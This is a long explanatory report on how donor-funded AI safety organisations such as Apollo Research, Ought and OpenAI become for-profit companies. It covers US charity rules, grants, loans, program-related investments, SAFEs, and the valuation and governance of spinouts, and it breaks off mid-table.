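# How donor-funded AI safety organisations become for-profit companies, and how their missions are governed

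## Why safety organisations start on donations and later seek investors

AI safety organisations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many begin as charities, or as projects within an established charity, and pay staff from donations. Since 2019 several have become companies that sell shares to investors, or set up such companies alongside the charity. The founders generally keep the stated purpose when they change the legal form.

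Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception, started in May 2023 as a project of Rethink Priorities, a charity that took in donations on its behalf. On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving this arrangement to become a company with outside investors. The venture fund 50Y led the first investment round, and nine other backers joined. The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit side at a value assessed by an outside firm it had hired. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance and research work. The old nonprofit's future was not yet decided, beyond a promise to spend its remaining funds on its mission.

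### Charities, sponsors, funds and companies

Here, a charity means an organisation exempt from US tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The tax authority, the IRS, requires it to operate exclusively for purposes on a statutory list, such as science or education, and forbids any of its earnings to go to a private shareholder or individual. The IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* guidance also bars a charity from operating for the benefit of its founder or the founder's family. A charity therefore has no owners who could hold shares, receive dividends, or sell it and keep the proceeds. It can pay salaries, charge for services and run a surplus, as long as the surplus goes back into its purpose. Donors get a tax deduction but no stake, so they receive no share of the value if the work they paid for later becomes valuable.

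Recognition as a charity takes time. Luthien, a small group with two founders who want to sell safety products for AI coding agents, was still waiting for the IRS in early 2026. A new project can avoid the wait by joining a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that legally houses the project and receives donations for it. Apollo Research, for example, asked donors to give to Rethink Priorities and send an email earmarking the gift, after which Rethink Priorities would assign all of the money to Apollo. A sponsored project can therefore offer American donors a tax deduction from its first day, even if it is months or years from having its own legal entity. But the donor has legally given to the sponsor, so a project that wants to leave has to transfer its work and money out of that charity.

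A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. According to the IRS, the charity has legal control over the money once it is in the account, and the donor can only advise on how the charity distributes and invests it. Money that has already earned the donor a tax deduction can therefore go into shares as well as grants, on the donor's advice.

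An ordinary company's shareholders own it, elect its directors, and collect dividends and the proceeds of any sale. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, notes that American startups typically organise as Delaware corporations because of tax, investors' expectations and lower transaction costs, and that founders, investors or both usually control them. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' financial interests.

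Unlike a charity, a company can offer investors and employees a large payoff. In *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), Weiss explains why that matters so much for AI. He says most startup investments fail, so investors need outsized profits from the few that succeed. Good engineers can compare the shares offered by large technology firms and other startups. A nonprofit finds either kind of payoff impossible or complicated to arrange.

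### Why donations come first

One reason AI safety organisations start as charities is that early safety research has nothing to sell. Research that depends mainly on ideas is also cheap enough for donors to fund. When OpenAI, now the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015, it had no products or revenue, and its founders believed that progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers, as OpenAI (2024) later recalled.

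The other reason is distrust of the profit motive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a 501(c)(3) nonprofit seemed the best structure for developing AI without profit incentives. Page Hedley, who co-wrote a public letter against OpenAI's later restructuring, told Frazier and colleagues that the founders worried in particular about Google, then the only company openly trying to build human-level AI.

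Founders still reason this way. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero as a nonprofit lab in June 2025 to insulate it from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Because the C$300 million comes from two governments, LawZero is less insulated from government pressure than this description suggests. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reported that former Google researchers started Sampura Research as a nonprofit in 2026, with $6.5 million raised and another $4.2 million pledged.

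A single large funder can cover much of the cost of a group the size of early Apollo. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support, bringing the total to about $3.7 million. At its launch, Apollo Research (2023) had estimated that it could use another $4–6 million effectively, so even a well-connected new group could have used more money than its main known grants supplied.

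### Four routes from charitable money to a company

The most direct route is a sale. A charity sells its IP to a new company, most of the staff move across, and the charity is left with cash, shares or both. In 2023 Ought, a nonprofit that used machine learning to support human reasoning, sold the IP for its research assistant, Elicit, to a new company and transferred most of its staff. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years unless Elicit returned profits. Apollo's 2026 move was similar, except that Apollo left a fiscal sponsor. A transaction in which a charity transfers a business, its IP or its staff to a for-profit company is called a spinout.

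In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, but kept it under the control of the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Most of the staff moved to the new company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with more conventional shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, now called OpenAI Group PBC.

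A project can also wind down without transferring anything, and its people can then found a company that starts from what they know. Luthien is the closest example. It formed a Delaware PBC as its main operating entity and described an IP transfer as "not applicable", because the founders had assigned their inventions directly to the PBC when they incorporated. It dealt individually with the people and organisations that had supported the nonprofit. Transferring nothing is the cheapest route and probably the hardest for an outsider to check, since without a sale there is no independent valuation to examine.

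Finally, charitable money can go into a company from its first day, as a grant or an investment. OpenAI LP is a partial example. Its first investors included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures. Charitable money can also come in through a SAFE, in which the funder pays now for shares to be issued at a later funding round.

These routes can overlap. OpenAI's subsidiary had a charity as its parent and a charitable foundation among its investors, and Apollo went through a sale but still takes philanthropic money. The table gives the main route in each case. It includes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for comparison, because Anthropic was a company from the start.

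| Organisation | Date | Route | Form before | Form after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Founding | None | Charity |
| OpenAI | March 2019 | Charity keeps a for-profit subsidiary | Charity | Charity controlling a capped-profit company |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Same route, with new share terms | Charity controlling a capped-profit company | Charity controlling a PBC, with a 26% stake |
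| Ought and Elicit | 2023 | Charity sells assets to a new company | Charity | PBC, with the charity as a shareholder |
| Apollo Research | January 2026 | Sale of IP to a new company | Project of a fiscal sponsor | PBC |
| Luthien | Early 2026 | Founders start a company | Nonprofit awaiting tax-deductible status | PBC |
| Anthropic | 2021 | None | None | PBC, with shares on the stock market since November 2026 |

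### The reasons they gave

OpenAI said in 2019 that it would need billions of dollars for computing and talent, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that balanced raising capital with serving its mission. Before its 2025 change, it said that investors at the scale it now needed wanted conventional equity. Ought's board wanted Elicit to be able to raise funding and grow. Apollo saw demand for its testing work rising quickly and doubted that a nonprofit could serve it at scale. Luthien had joined a startup programme, Seldon Lab, that requires a for-profit structure, and it found grant cycles slower than the market it hoped to influence. Anthropic did not need to convert, but in the Associated Press' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* its president, Daniela Amodei, defends the public benefit corporation (PBC) form as a way for investors, employees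 and outsiders to understand the company's intentions and hold it to them.

These accounts come from the organisations themselves, which all had an interest in making the change look necessary. OpenAI's is the easiest to check against numbers. Its early supporters committed $1 billion in 2015, according to Weiss, but by OpenAI's count the nonprofit raised $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building human-level AI would take on the order of $10 billion, roughly seventy times the cash it had collected. Within the year, the new company raised over $100 million in its first round and $1 billion from Microsoft, together about eight times the cash donations.

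Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the group would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Fortune (2019) compared this with the United Way, a charity network that reported raising $4.6 billion every year. At that rate, $10 billion is only a bit over two years of income, so charities could raise such a sum, but one research lab with no products could not plausibly get it from donors. Sums have grown a great deal since. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

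The smaller organisations can't make the same argument, and mostly they don't. Elicit's first round as a company was $9 million, led by the same fund that later led Apollo's, and donors do give sums of that size to safety work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy). But by 2023 Elicit had a product, which it said over 200,000 researchers used every month, and donors have less reason to pay for product managers than for research. Apollo and Luthien also changed form to build things that customers would buy. All three wanted to do work that investors fund more readily than charities do, and in Luthien's case faster, so it would be wrong to say that they changed because donations ran out.

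Philanthropy in this field also depends on the AI companies. Stan's main point is that the next wave of safety grants will come only after AI companies list their shares. If a safety group stays a charity to keep away from the market, its budget may still rise and fall with an AI lab's share price.

### Ownership, payment and control

Three questions govern every case: who owns the work, who is paid, and who decides.

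The software, research results and name that a charity's staff build with donated money belong to the charity. Private benefit rules forbid it to transfer these assets to private parties for less than fair value, which is why both Ought and Apollo brought in outside valuers. Luthien instead had its founders assign their inventions directly to the company. Whether this fully resolves the issue depends on what the founders made, when they made it, and whose money they used.

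Donors are never paid themselves, though the charity may collect on their behalf. A charity that takes cash gets a fixed sum, while one that takes shares gets a part of whatever the company becomes worth, which may be nothing. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the new structure took effect, nearly a thousand times the cash that donors had put in.

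Companies can raise money from investors without giving them a proportional share of control. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its entire board. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a mission director, a board member whose job is to put the company's stated purpose first, and gave it to Daniel Kokotajlo. Luthien's founders hold shares with seven times the usual votes. Their charter also provides for a mission director elected by an outside body, but they have deferred filling the seat and have not set a date for it.

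## How donor money enters: grants, loans and SAFEs

A donor can pay for the same research through a grant, a loan or an investment, and the choice largely determines what the donor can ask for if the project later becomes a company. The table starts with instruments that give the donor no financial claim and ends with one that gives the donor a share of the company.

| Instrument | Who can receive it | What the funder holds | If the project moves to a new company |
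|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a charity | A charity or a sponsored project | A promise about how the charity will spend the money | The funder has no claim on the company |
| Non-dilutive grant | A company | The same promise, usually with reports | The old company remains bound, and the funder has no shares |
| Loan | A charity or a company | A debt | The old borrower still owes the money |
| Program-related investment | Usually a company, sometimes a charity | A debt or shares, plus a written commitment on use | The foundation has to check that the investment still qualifies |
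| SAFE | A company that can issue shares | A right to future shares | The right stays with the company that issued it |

A lender ranks ahead of a SAFE holder for repayment if the company fails. But a lender never gets back more than the debt and its interest, while the value of a SAFE has no upper limit.

### Grants to a charity

A grant to a charity is a gift with conditions. Almost anyone can make one, including foundations, individuals and donor-advised funds. The recipient needs charity status or a fiscal sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), which recommends grants for the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn to pay, turns away individual researchers without a sponsor.

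The funder can restrict the money to a purpose, ask for reports and attach terms on intellectual property. By default, recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds must release all the intellectual property under open licences. The fund makes exceptions for work that publication could weaken, such as the design of components that reveal tampering. If the project later moves from the charity to a new company, the company doesn't need to buy any code that the charity has published under a permissive licence. Its competitors can use the code too, so the charity has less to sell.

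A grant gives the funder no stake in the organisation, and often no say in a later change of legal form. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Agreement Provisions* list events that a grantee must report promptly, including a change of chief executive, another large funder's decision to stop funding, and legal claims over harassment, financial impropriety or breach of duty. The list does not include a plan to sell the charity's main project to a company. The charity would still have to spend the grant on its stated purpose, but these clauses would not oblige it to tell the foundation before a sale.

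If the project moves, any unspent grant stays with the charity, and the donor has no claim on the buyer. Luthien dealt with its supporters case by case, which suggests that their grants had no common rule for a change of legal form. According to Luthien, Apollo had told its funders since 2023 that it might become a company.

### Grants to a company

Many founders do not know that a charity can also give money to a company and take no shares in return. US foundations rarely do it. Stanford Law School's *For-Profit Grant Funding Guidance* (2025) estimates that probably less than 5% of foundation money reaches companies each year. The underlying survey covered 1,136 foundations, which gave away $984 million in 2024. Of that, $51 million went to recipients other than 501(c)(3) charities, and the foundations put another $12 million into program-related investments. Together these are about 6%,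 but some of the $51 million may have gone to advocacy groups or foreign charities. Nearly a quarter of foundation grants went to organisations that the survey could not classify, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The main obstacle is a tax rule called expenditure responsibility. A private foundation that gives money to a company has to check beforehand, and monitor afterwards, that the company uses it only for a charitable purpose. Foundations therefore seldom pay a company's general running costs. They fund a particular project for a fixed period, and they ask for more than an investor would:

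- Before the grant, the company explains in writing why a grant is the most efficient or effective way to reach the charitable purpose. It submits a detailed budget and agrees on measures of success.
- During the grant, it keeps the money apart from its other assets, tracks the hours that employees spend on the project, and reports every year.
- At the end, it returns whatever it has not spent.

The company can make a profit from the project, as long as the profit is incidental to the charitable result.

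Some foundations also set terms on what the company invents. According to Stanford Law School, the Gates Foundation requires companies to make products available at an affordable price to the people it is trying to help, though they can sell at a profit in rich countries. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative wants free access for all academic and non-commercial use, and the Hewlett Foundation wants open licences. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* let a grantee delay publication for a reasonable period, but only to seek patent protection. A company that hopes to raise venture capital later has to weigh these terms, because investors will ask who else can use the technology.

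Tallinn's arrangement is much lighter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes funding recommendations but pays out no money itself. When it recommends a company, the money comes from its companion, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a PBC whose main client is Tallinn. The fund planned to recommend $20–40 million to charities and companies together in 2026. A company must be incorporated and have a bank account before it applies. The funders then decide case by case whether to offer a non-dilutive grant or an investment.

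The fund can recommend charities in most countries, but it normally limits companies to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. A company elsewhere may still qualify, but probably with stricter open-source commitments or other legal restrictions, so that the spending looks responsible under US charity law and norms. Companies also wait longer for their money. A charity typically receives it within about 20 business days, unless checks by a donor-advised fund add one to three months. A company has to go through background checks that can take one to three months.

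SFC's sample award letter, *Grant Funding Award*, offers "non-dilutive (i.e., non-investment) funding" on five short terms. The company may use the money only for the stated purpose unless SFC agrees otherwise in writing. The company must also provide any agreed reports and protect SFC against claims arising from the company's business. It may not assign its rights or obligations under the grant. California law governs the letter.

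These terms do not require the company to repay unspent money, and they give SFC no right to buy shares later. They also do not mention intellectual property, so the fund's open-source rule would have to be set out in the stated purpose or a further document. SFC is a company rather than a private foundation, which is probably why its letter is so much less demanding than the agreements Stanford Law School describes. The ban on assignment helps SFC because, if the company sells its project to a new company, the grant cannot transfer with it unless SFC agrees. If the company only changes its own form, for instance by becoming a PBC, it is still the same legal person and the terms continue to bind it.

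### Loans

Both charities and companies can borrow, and a loan is the only one of the three instruments that gives a funder a financial claim on a charity. The lender can ask for interest, security and a repayment date, and can waive any of them. Adler & Colvin, a law firm that advises nonprofits, found that the IRS had accepted annual interest rates from 0% to 15% on charitable loans by foundations. Some of these foundations took full mortgages and guarantees, while others took no security and were willing to turn the loan into a grant. One private foundation described to the IRS a programme of high-risk loans in which it might charge no interest, ask for only part of the money back, or forgive the debt. Loans this lenient differ from grants mainly in that the lender can decide later whether to ask for repayment.

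One such loan in this field went to Ink & Switch, a research lab that works on software tools. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund arranged the $400,000 loan through Manifund, a charity that lets chosen donors and experts direct its grants. Ink & Switch said the loan would let the team focus on its work instead of constantly juggling cash flow. A loan suits a group with expected but irregular income, because the group can repay it without giving up any ownership.

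If a charity borrows money and then spins out its project by selling it to a new company, the charity still owes the loan and can use the sale price to repay it. The lender has no claim on the new company unless that company agrees to take over the debt. The loan contract can let the lender demand early repayment if the project is sold or departs from its purpose. Impact Terms' *Term Sheets*, a public collection of unusual financing documents, includes a foundation loan with an "impact-triggered default". But the lender gets back at most its money, even if the new company becomes worth billions.

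### Program-related investments

A program-related investment (PRI) is an investment, such as a loan, share purchase or guarantee, that a US private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*, PRIs are exempt from the 10% tax that a foundation owes on investments that jeopardise its charitable purposes. A foundation would want this exemption for an investment such as a start-up with no revenue.

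The IRS sets three conditions:

1. The primary purpose is to accomplish one or more of the foundation's charitable purposes.
2. Producing income or a gain in value is not a significant purpose.
3. Influencing legislation or taking part in a candidate's campaign is not a purpose.

The foundation must also show that it would not have made the investment without the charitable purpose. For the second condition, the IRS considers whether investors who want only profit would be likely to invest on the same terms. The test concerns the foundation's purpose, so a large profit does not by itself disqualify the investment.

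In one of the worked examples the Treasury published in the Federal Register (2016), a drug company will not develop a vaccine for a disease of poor countries because the expected return is too low. A foundation buys common stock in a subsidiary that the company sets up to develop the vaccine. In return, the subsidiary must sell the vaccine at an affordable price to poor people in developing countries and promptly publish its research results. By analogy, a foundation could buy shares in a company that tests AI models and require it to publish its methods. One commenter asked the Treasury to remove the publication requirement from the example. The Treasury kept it but added that other arrangements could qualify.

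In the second example, which is closer to an ordinary start-up, a new recycling business in a developing country has raised money from a few commercial investors who care about waste, but the expected return is too low to attract more. A foundation buys common stock on the same terms as those first investors. The investment qualifies even though the return could be high if the business succeeds. In a variation, the business offers the foundation shares to persuade it to make a cheap loan that commercial investors have refused, and this also qualifies.

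Commercial investors had turned down the deal in all these examples. A foundation that bought into Apollo's first round on the same terms as the lead venture fund would have struggled to argue that investors who want only profit would stay away. Approval was still possible. Adler & Colvin describe a ruling in which the IRS approved a foundation's $600,000 share of a $10 million partnership that private individuals were also investing in. But the case is easiest to make for a very young company, or for work that customers will not pay for.

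Being a PBC does not help. The Treasury declined commenters' requests for examples involving benefit corporations because the status makes no difference to the result. A foundation does not need advance IRS approval, but it cannot rely on a ruling issued to another foundation. Adler & Colvin note that foundations are more comfortable when a regulation or ruling already supports the type of investment. None of the 2016 examples involves AI, but the vaccine example accepts scientific research in the public interest as a purpose, and safety research could plausibly count.

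Under the IRS's *Terms of program-related investments*, the company must sign a written commitment to use the money only for the investment's purpose and to repay anything it does not use that way. If the foundation holds shares, the law on payments to shareholders limits that repayment. The company must also agree to send a full financial report at least once a year, let the foundation inspect its books, and not spend the money on lobbying or elections.

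If the company changes direction, the foundation has to reassess the investment. The foundation can alter the terms to protect its money without losing the exemption. If the investment starts to serve an illegal purpose, or the private purposes of the foundation or its managers, it stops being program-related. The foundation then has 30 days from learning of the change before the tax can apply. The IRS's list of critical changes does not include a change of legal form alone, so the investment's status depends on whether the company still does the work for which the foundation invested.

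PRIs count towards the 5% of net investment assets that a private foundation has to distribute each year, so a foundation can make one in place of a grant. A foundation that mainly wants a return can instead make a mission-related investment, which comes out of its endowment and usually aims at a market rate. If a foundation joins a venture round on the same terms as the venture funds, its investment probably fits better in this second category.

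### SAFEs

The start-up programme Y Combinator introduced the SAFE (Simple Agreement for Future Equity) in late 2013 and replaced it with a "post-money" version in 2018, according to its *Download the Safe*. Carta's *YC's Post-Money SAFE Changed How Pre-Seed Fundraising Works* found that 82% of SAFEs were post-money, based on data from nearly 120,000 signed on Carta's share-management service.

In principle, anyone whom US securities law counts as an accredited investor can buy one, including a foundation or other charity. Y Combinator's *SAFE (Simple Agreement for Future Equity)* (2023) works as follows:

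1. The investor and the company agree on a purchase amount and a valuation cap, the highest company value at which the SAFE converts into shares. The investor pays, and the company issues no shares yet.
2. The company carries on until it sells preferred stock (shares with priority over ordinary ones) at a fixed valuation. This is called a priced round. The round can be of any size.
3. When the round closes, the SAFE converts automatically, and the holder cannot refuse. The holder gets the number of shares that the purchase amount would buy at the new investors' price, or at the SAFE's own price, whichever number is larger.
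4. The SAFE ends, and its holder is now an ordinary preferred shareholder.

The SAFE's own price is the cap divided by the company's total number of shares just before the round. The total includes the shares that the SAFEs themselves will turn into. Dividing the purchase amount by this price gives the holder's number of shares, and dividing that by the total number of shares gives the holder's percentage. The total appears in both divisions and cancels out, which leaves a simple rule:

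ownership before the new round = purchase amount / post-money valuation cap

Suppose an investor pays $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million post-money cap. That buys 1% of the company before the next round. If the founders hold 9.9 million shares, the SAFE will become 100,000 shares out of 10 million, at $1 each.

The company then raises $5 million at a post-money valuation of $25 million, which values it at $20 million before the investment. Because it has 10 million shares before the round, the new investors pay $2 a share and get 2.5 million shares, or 20% of the company. The SAFE holder still has 100,000 shares, but there are now 12.5 million in total, so the holder's stake falls from 1% to 0.8%. Those shares are worth $200,000 at the new price, twice what the holder paid. Without the cap, the $100,000 would have bought only 50,000 shares. This example ignores option pools, which are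 shares set aside for employees. A new or larger pool in the same round would reduce the holder's percentage further.

If the company does badly, the cap does not limit how much of it the founders give up. Suppose instead that the company raises $2 million when investors value it at only $6 million. The new price is below the SAFE's own price, so the holder converts at the new price and gets 1.67% before the round and 1.25% after it. Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* warns founders that a SAFE can convert at the new price in this case, and also when the new valuation is only slightly above the cap.

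Under the post-money version, further SAFEs also dilute the founders and early staff rather than earlier SAFE holders. If the company in the example sells 20 such SAFEs for $2 million in total, each holder still has 1%, and the original owners are down to 80%. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm for technology companies, cautioned that founders who are casual about SAFEs might not notice that every extra dollar dilutes them this way.

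A SAFE pays no interest and has no maturity date, so the holder cannot demand repayment after a set time. If the company covers its costs from sales or grants and never raises a priced round, the SAFE could stay outstanding for many years. If the company pays a cash dividend on its common stock, the holder gets a matching payment. At a sale or a stock market listing, the holder gets either the amount it invested or the value of the shares the SAFE would convert into, whichever is more.

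Under the standard text, the holder also has no right to vote, for directors or on any other matter, or to receive notice of meetings until the SAFE converts. The company can change the terms of all SAFEs of the same kind if investors with more than half of the money in them agree, though it cannot reduce the purchase amount this way. If a PBC dropped its public benefit before its first priced round, its SAFE holders would keep their right to shares but could not vote against the change.

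The standard SAFE also does not restrict how the company spends the money. A private foundation that wants to treat a SAFE as a PRI therefore needs a separate signed agreement covering use of the funds, reporting and lobbying. Changing the SAFE itself would be awkward, because both sides declare in it that they have not modified the form beyond filling in the blanks.

McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the Safe AI Fund would invest $100,000 in each company on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, the same terms as in the example above. The fund backs start-ups that work on the safety, security and responsible use of AI. Most of them are based in the US, according to *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a listing of the offer. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promises ordinary start-up mentoring, with weekly office hours and help in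 raising more money.

### Why early grants carry no claim on a later company

A charity cannot issue a SAFE, because a SAFE gives the investor a right to "certain shares of the Company's Capital Stock" and a charity has no stock. It also cannot hold a priced round to convert the SAFE into shares.

As a result, the funders of the earliest and riskiest work have the weakest claim on what comes of it. Open Philanthropy's start-up grant to Apollo was about $1.5 million. Invested in a company through a SAFE with the Safe AI Fund's $10 million cap, that sum would have bought about 15% before the first priced round. This only illustrates the scale, because Apollo was then a sponsored project with no shares to sell, and the same money would have bought a smaller stake at a higher cap.

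Few remedies are documented. The closest is the recoverable grant, which the recipient repays only if an agreed event happens. Mercer (2025) drafted templates for recoverable grants, returnable grants and loans. LOCUS Impact Investing's *Recoverable Grant Agreement* is a model for a community foundation that gives money to a nonprofit. A funder could name a spinout as the event that triggers repayment, which would recover the grant but give the funder no share in the company's growth.

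A foundation that invests in a company could also agree at the start to sell its shares if the company abandons the safety work. In discussing its 2016 examples, the Treasury noted that an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose can be an important sign that the purpose is genuine. An exit condition helps only a funder who already holds shares.

A right to invest later would be more valuable, and Y Combinator publishes a standard version for SAFE holders, a side letter that lets them buy enough of the next priced round to keep their percentage. It works only with SAFEs that have a valuation cap, because the cap determines the percentage. A grant has no cap, so the donor and recipient would have to write a new agreement that binds a company that does not yet exist. A donor who receives a valuable right in return for a gift may also lose part of the tax deduction. No AI safety funder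 is known to have published a grant that converts into shares or gives the donor the right to invest in a later spinout.

Funders have more often changed the form of funding. Manifund now prefers investments and loans to non-dilutive grants for companies, especially for $100,000 or more, because it thinks they encourage disciplined spending and give credit to the right people. It has not published any comparison of results to support this view. Zhang arranged investments through Manifund of $400,000 in Equistamp, which works on testing AI models, and $350,000 in Seldon, the start-up programme that Luthien joined. Manifund's general policy is to return any proceeds to the account of the person who directed the investment.

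The Seldon investment also shows how charitable money can push a project towards becoming a company, because Seldon accepts only for-profits. Manifund's own incubator, Surplus, encourages founders to start companies and reserves grants for committed nonprofits, warning them that "we'll try to argue you out of this". It points out that charities can invest in companies and buy services from them. Manifund is also interested in donors who promise to buy a finished piece of safety work. Its first example is a $10,000 agreement to buy three long essays from a magazine, The New Critic. Such a buyer gets the work but no claim on the seller, whatever legal form the seller later takes.

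## Moving a project out of a charity, step by step

Early donors to a charity have no claim on a company that later takes over one of its projects. Only the charity can be paid for the work, and its one chance is when it sells the project. In this field the buyers are usually the people who founded the project and still run it, so most of the procedure exists to stop them from setting their own price.

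Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah (2025), lawyers at Morrison & Foerster who advise on spinouts, describe two ways to arrange the sale. The charity can create a subsidiary, move the project into it and sell all or most of the shares to investors. Or the buyers can set up their own company, which buys the project and may give the charity a minority stake. Ought and Apollo seem to have used the second way. The lawyers' clients come from fields such as education and climate data. ACT, best known for its college admissions test, sold its business to a new PBC, keeping a minority stake while the investment firm Nexus Capital holds the majority. The First Street Foundation sold most of its climate-risk analytics firm in a deal valued at $21 million. ACT was bargaining with an outside investor, whereas an AI safety charity is more likely to be bargaining with its own chief executive.

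### Insiders and fair market value

A charity may not accept less than fair market value for its assets. Fair market value is the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on if neither had to make the deal and both knew the relevant facts.

If the charity accepts less than the project is worth, it can break the tax rules against private inurement or private benefit. Private inurement means that an insider, such as a founder or director, gets a charity's money or property without giving equal value in return. The law forbids it in any amount. Private benefit also covers outsiders, but the law tolerates it as a minor side effect of charitable work, as when a free course in AI safety helps the companies that later hire its students. If a charity sells software worth $2 million to its founder's company for $500,000, the $1.5 million shortfall is private inurement. If the buyer is a stranger,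 the shortfall is private benefit, and far too large to count as a minor side effect.

The IRS can revoke the charity's tax exemption, but that punishes the charity, which was underpaid. Section 4958 of the tax code therefore taxes the person who gained. The founder in this example would have to return the $1.5 million with interest and pay a tax of $375,000, which is 25% of the $1.5 million. A founder who didn't return the money in time would owe another 200%, or $3 million. Directors who knowingly approved the sale would owe a 10% tax, capped at $20,000 for the transaction.

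These taxes apply to "disqualified persons", meaning anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years. According to Santos and colleagues, the group includes founders, substantial donors, directors, officers, key employees and their families. It can also include someone who manages only one part of the charity, if that part makes up a substantial portion of its activities or budget. The head of a project at a fiscal sponsor could therefore be a disqualified person of the sponsor. A company also counts if disqualified persons hold more than 35% of its votes, as they will in most companies that a charity's founders set up to buy their own project.

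A founder can't escape the rules by resigning shortly before the sale, because of the five-year look-back. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a summary of Ought's tax filings, lists the founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, as chief executive until August 2023, so anything he received from Ought would remain subject to these rules until at least August 2028.

The look-back can also cover salaries at the new company, but only if the charity controls it. If the charity holds less than half of the equity, Santos and colleagues see no restriction on what the company pays its managers, even those who were disqualified persons at the charity. This gives founders who expect to pay themselves in shares a reason to keep the charity's stake below 50%, besides any wish to own more of the company.

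### Choosing who decides for the charity

The charity starts by forming a committee of directors who have no stake in the buyer. Santos and colleagues call directors disinterested only if they have acknowledged that they will not join the new company or have a financial interest in it or in the buyer. They advise settling this as early as possible. Directors with a conflict stay out of the negotiations, the board's discussion and the vote. The committee can still ask for their views, and will usually have to, because they know the work best.

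Using a careful committee also has a legal advantage. Under Treasury regulations, the IRS must presume that a price is fair if directors without a conflict approved the deal in advance, relied on suitable data about value and wrote down their reasons at the time. The IRS can still challenge the price, but it has to produce the evidence. If the charity skips any of these steps, the founders and directors may have to prove years later that the price was not too low.

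The step is awkward for small charities because they have so few people. Ought had three voting directors in February 2023, including Stuhlmüller. Once the founders step aside, the remaining directors may be volunteers who have never sold a business. Santos and colleagues suggest that the charity hire a temporary consultant to negotiate, or choose a disinterested director who knows such deals.

Even a perfect committee is at a disadvantage, because it depends on the founders to explain what the software does and which parts are worth keeping. The founders also choose when to leave, and the staff will probably follow them, so a committee that refuses their offer might be left with code and nobody to develop it. Unlike outside buyers, founders who buy their own project often don't have to worry that the charity will sell to somebody else.

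### Valuing work that has no revenue

Santos and colleagues treat a formal valuation by an independent third party as compulsory. Without one, neither the committee nor anyone defending the sale later can show that the price was fair. The valuer should work for the charity, since its directors must decide whether to accept the price.

Valuers usually estimate an asset's value from what it cost to build, what it will earn, or what buyers paid for similar assets. Ought's accounts show how difficult this can be. Siviq's *Ought Inc*, which republishes the charity's tax returns, puts Ought's total spending in the six years to February 2023 at about $7.7 million. That covered all of Ought's work, so Elicit alone cost less. Earnings were no help, because Ought took in just $4,000 from its services in the last of those years. The figure rose to $795,267 the following year, when Ought sold Elicit,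 but a valuer in early 2023 would have had to guess at that growth.

Ought's balance sheet was even less useful. It showed all of the charity's intangible assets at $9,922, because accounting rules generally treat research as an expense rather than an asset. The best market evidence was probably Elicit's $9 million investment round, but those investors were buying a share of a company with a team and a plan, while the charity was selling only the software and the rights to it.

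The hardest part is separating the software from the people who wrote it. Staff can leave, and California, where many of these groups work, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining or founding a competitor. Departing staff can't take the code or confidential documents, but they remember which approaches failed and could write new software for the same purpose. A rational buyer therefore won't pay much more for the old code than the cost of replacing it, including the delay.

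Ought's payroll gives a rough idea of that limit. It paid about $1.7 million in salaries and benefits in the year to February 2023. If the same team could have rebuilt the product in six months (a guess for illustration), the code would have saved a buyer roughly $900,000 in pay and six months in a fast-moving market. The time could easily be worth more than the pay.

How much the charity gets depends on how the valuer splits the company's value between code and people. In the SAFE example, investors valued the company at $20 million before they put in $5 million. If the valuer attributes 10% of the $20 million to software the company got from a charity, the charity should receive $2 million. If the valuer attributes 40%, it should receive $8 million. Each percentage point moves $200,000 between the charity and the founders. The founders know best how much the company depends on the charity's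 code, and they gain if the valuer thinks that dependence is small.

### Choosing the form of payment

The committee next decides what it will accept in exchange. Santos and colleagues list five options, which can be combined: cash, shares, a note (a promise to pay later), a licence back to the charity and a share of revenue. The total value must at least equal the valuation.

| Payment | What the charity gets | Main weakness |
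|---|---|---|
| Cash | A certain sum at closing | No gain if the company grows, and a new company may have little cash |
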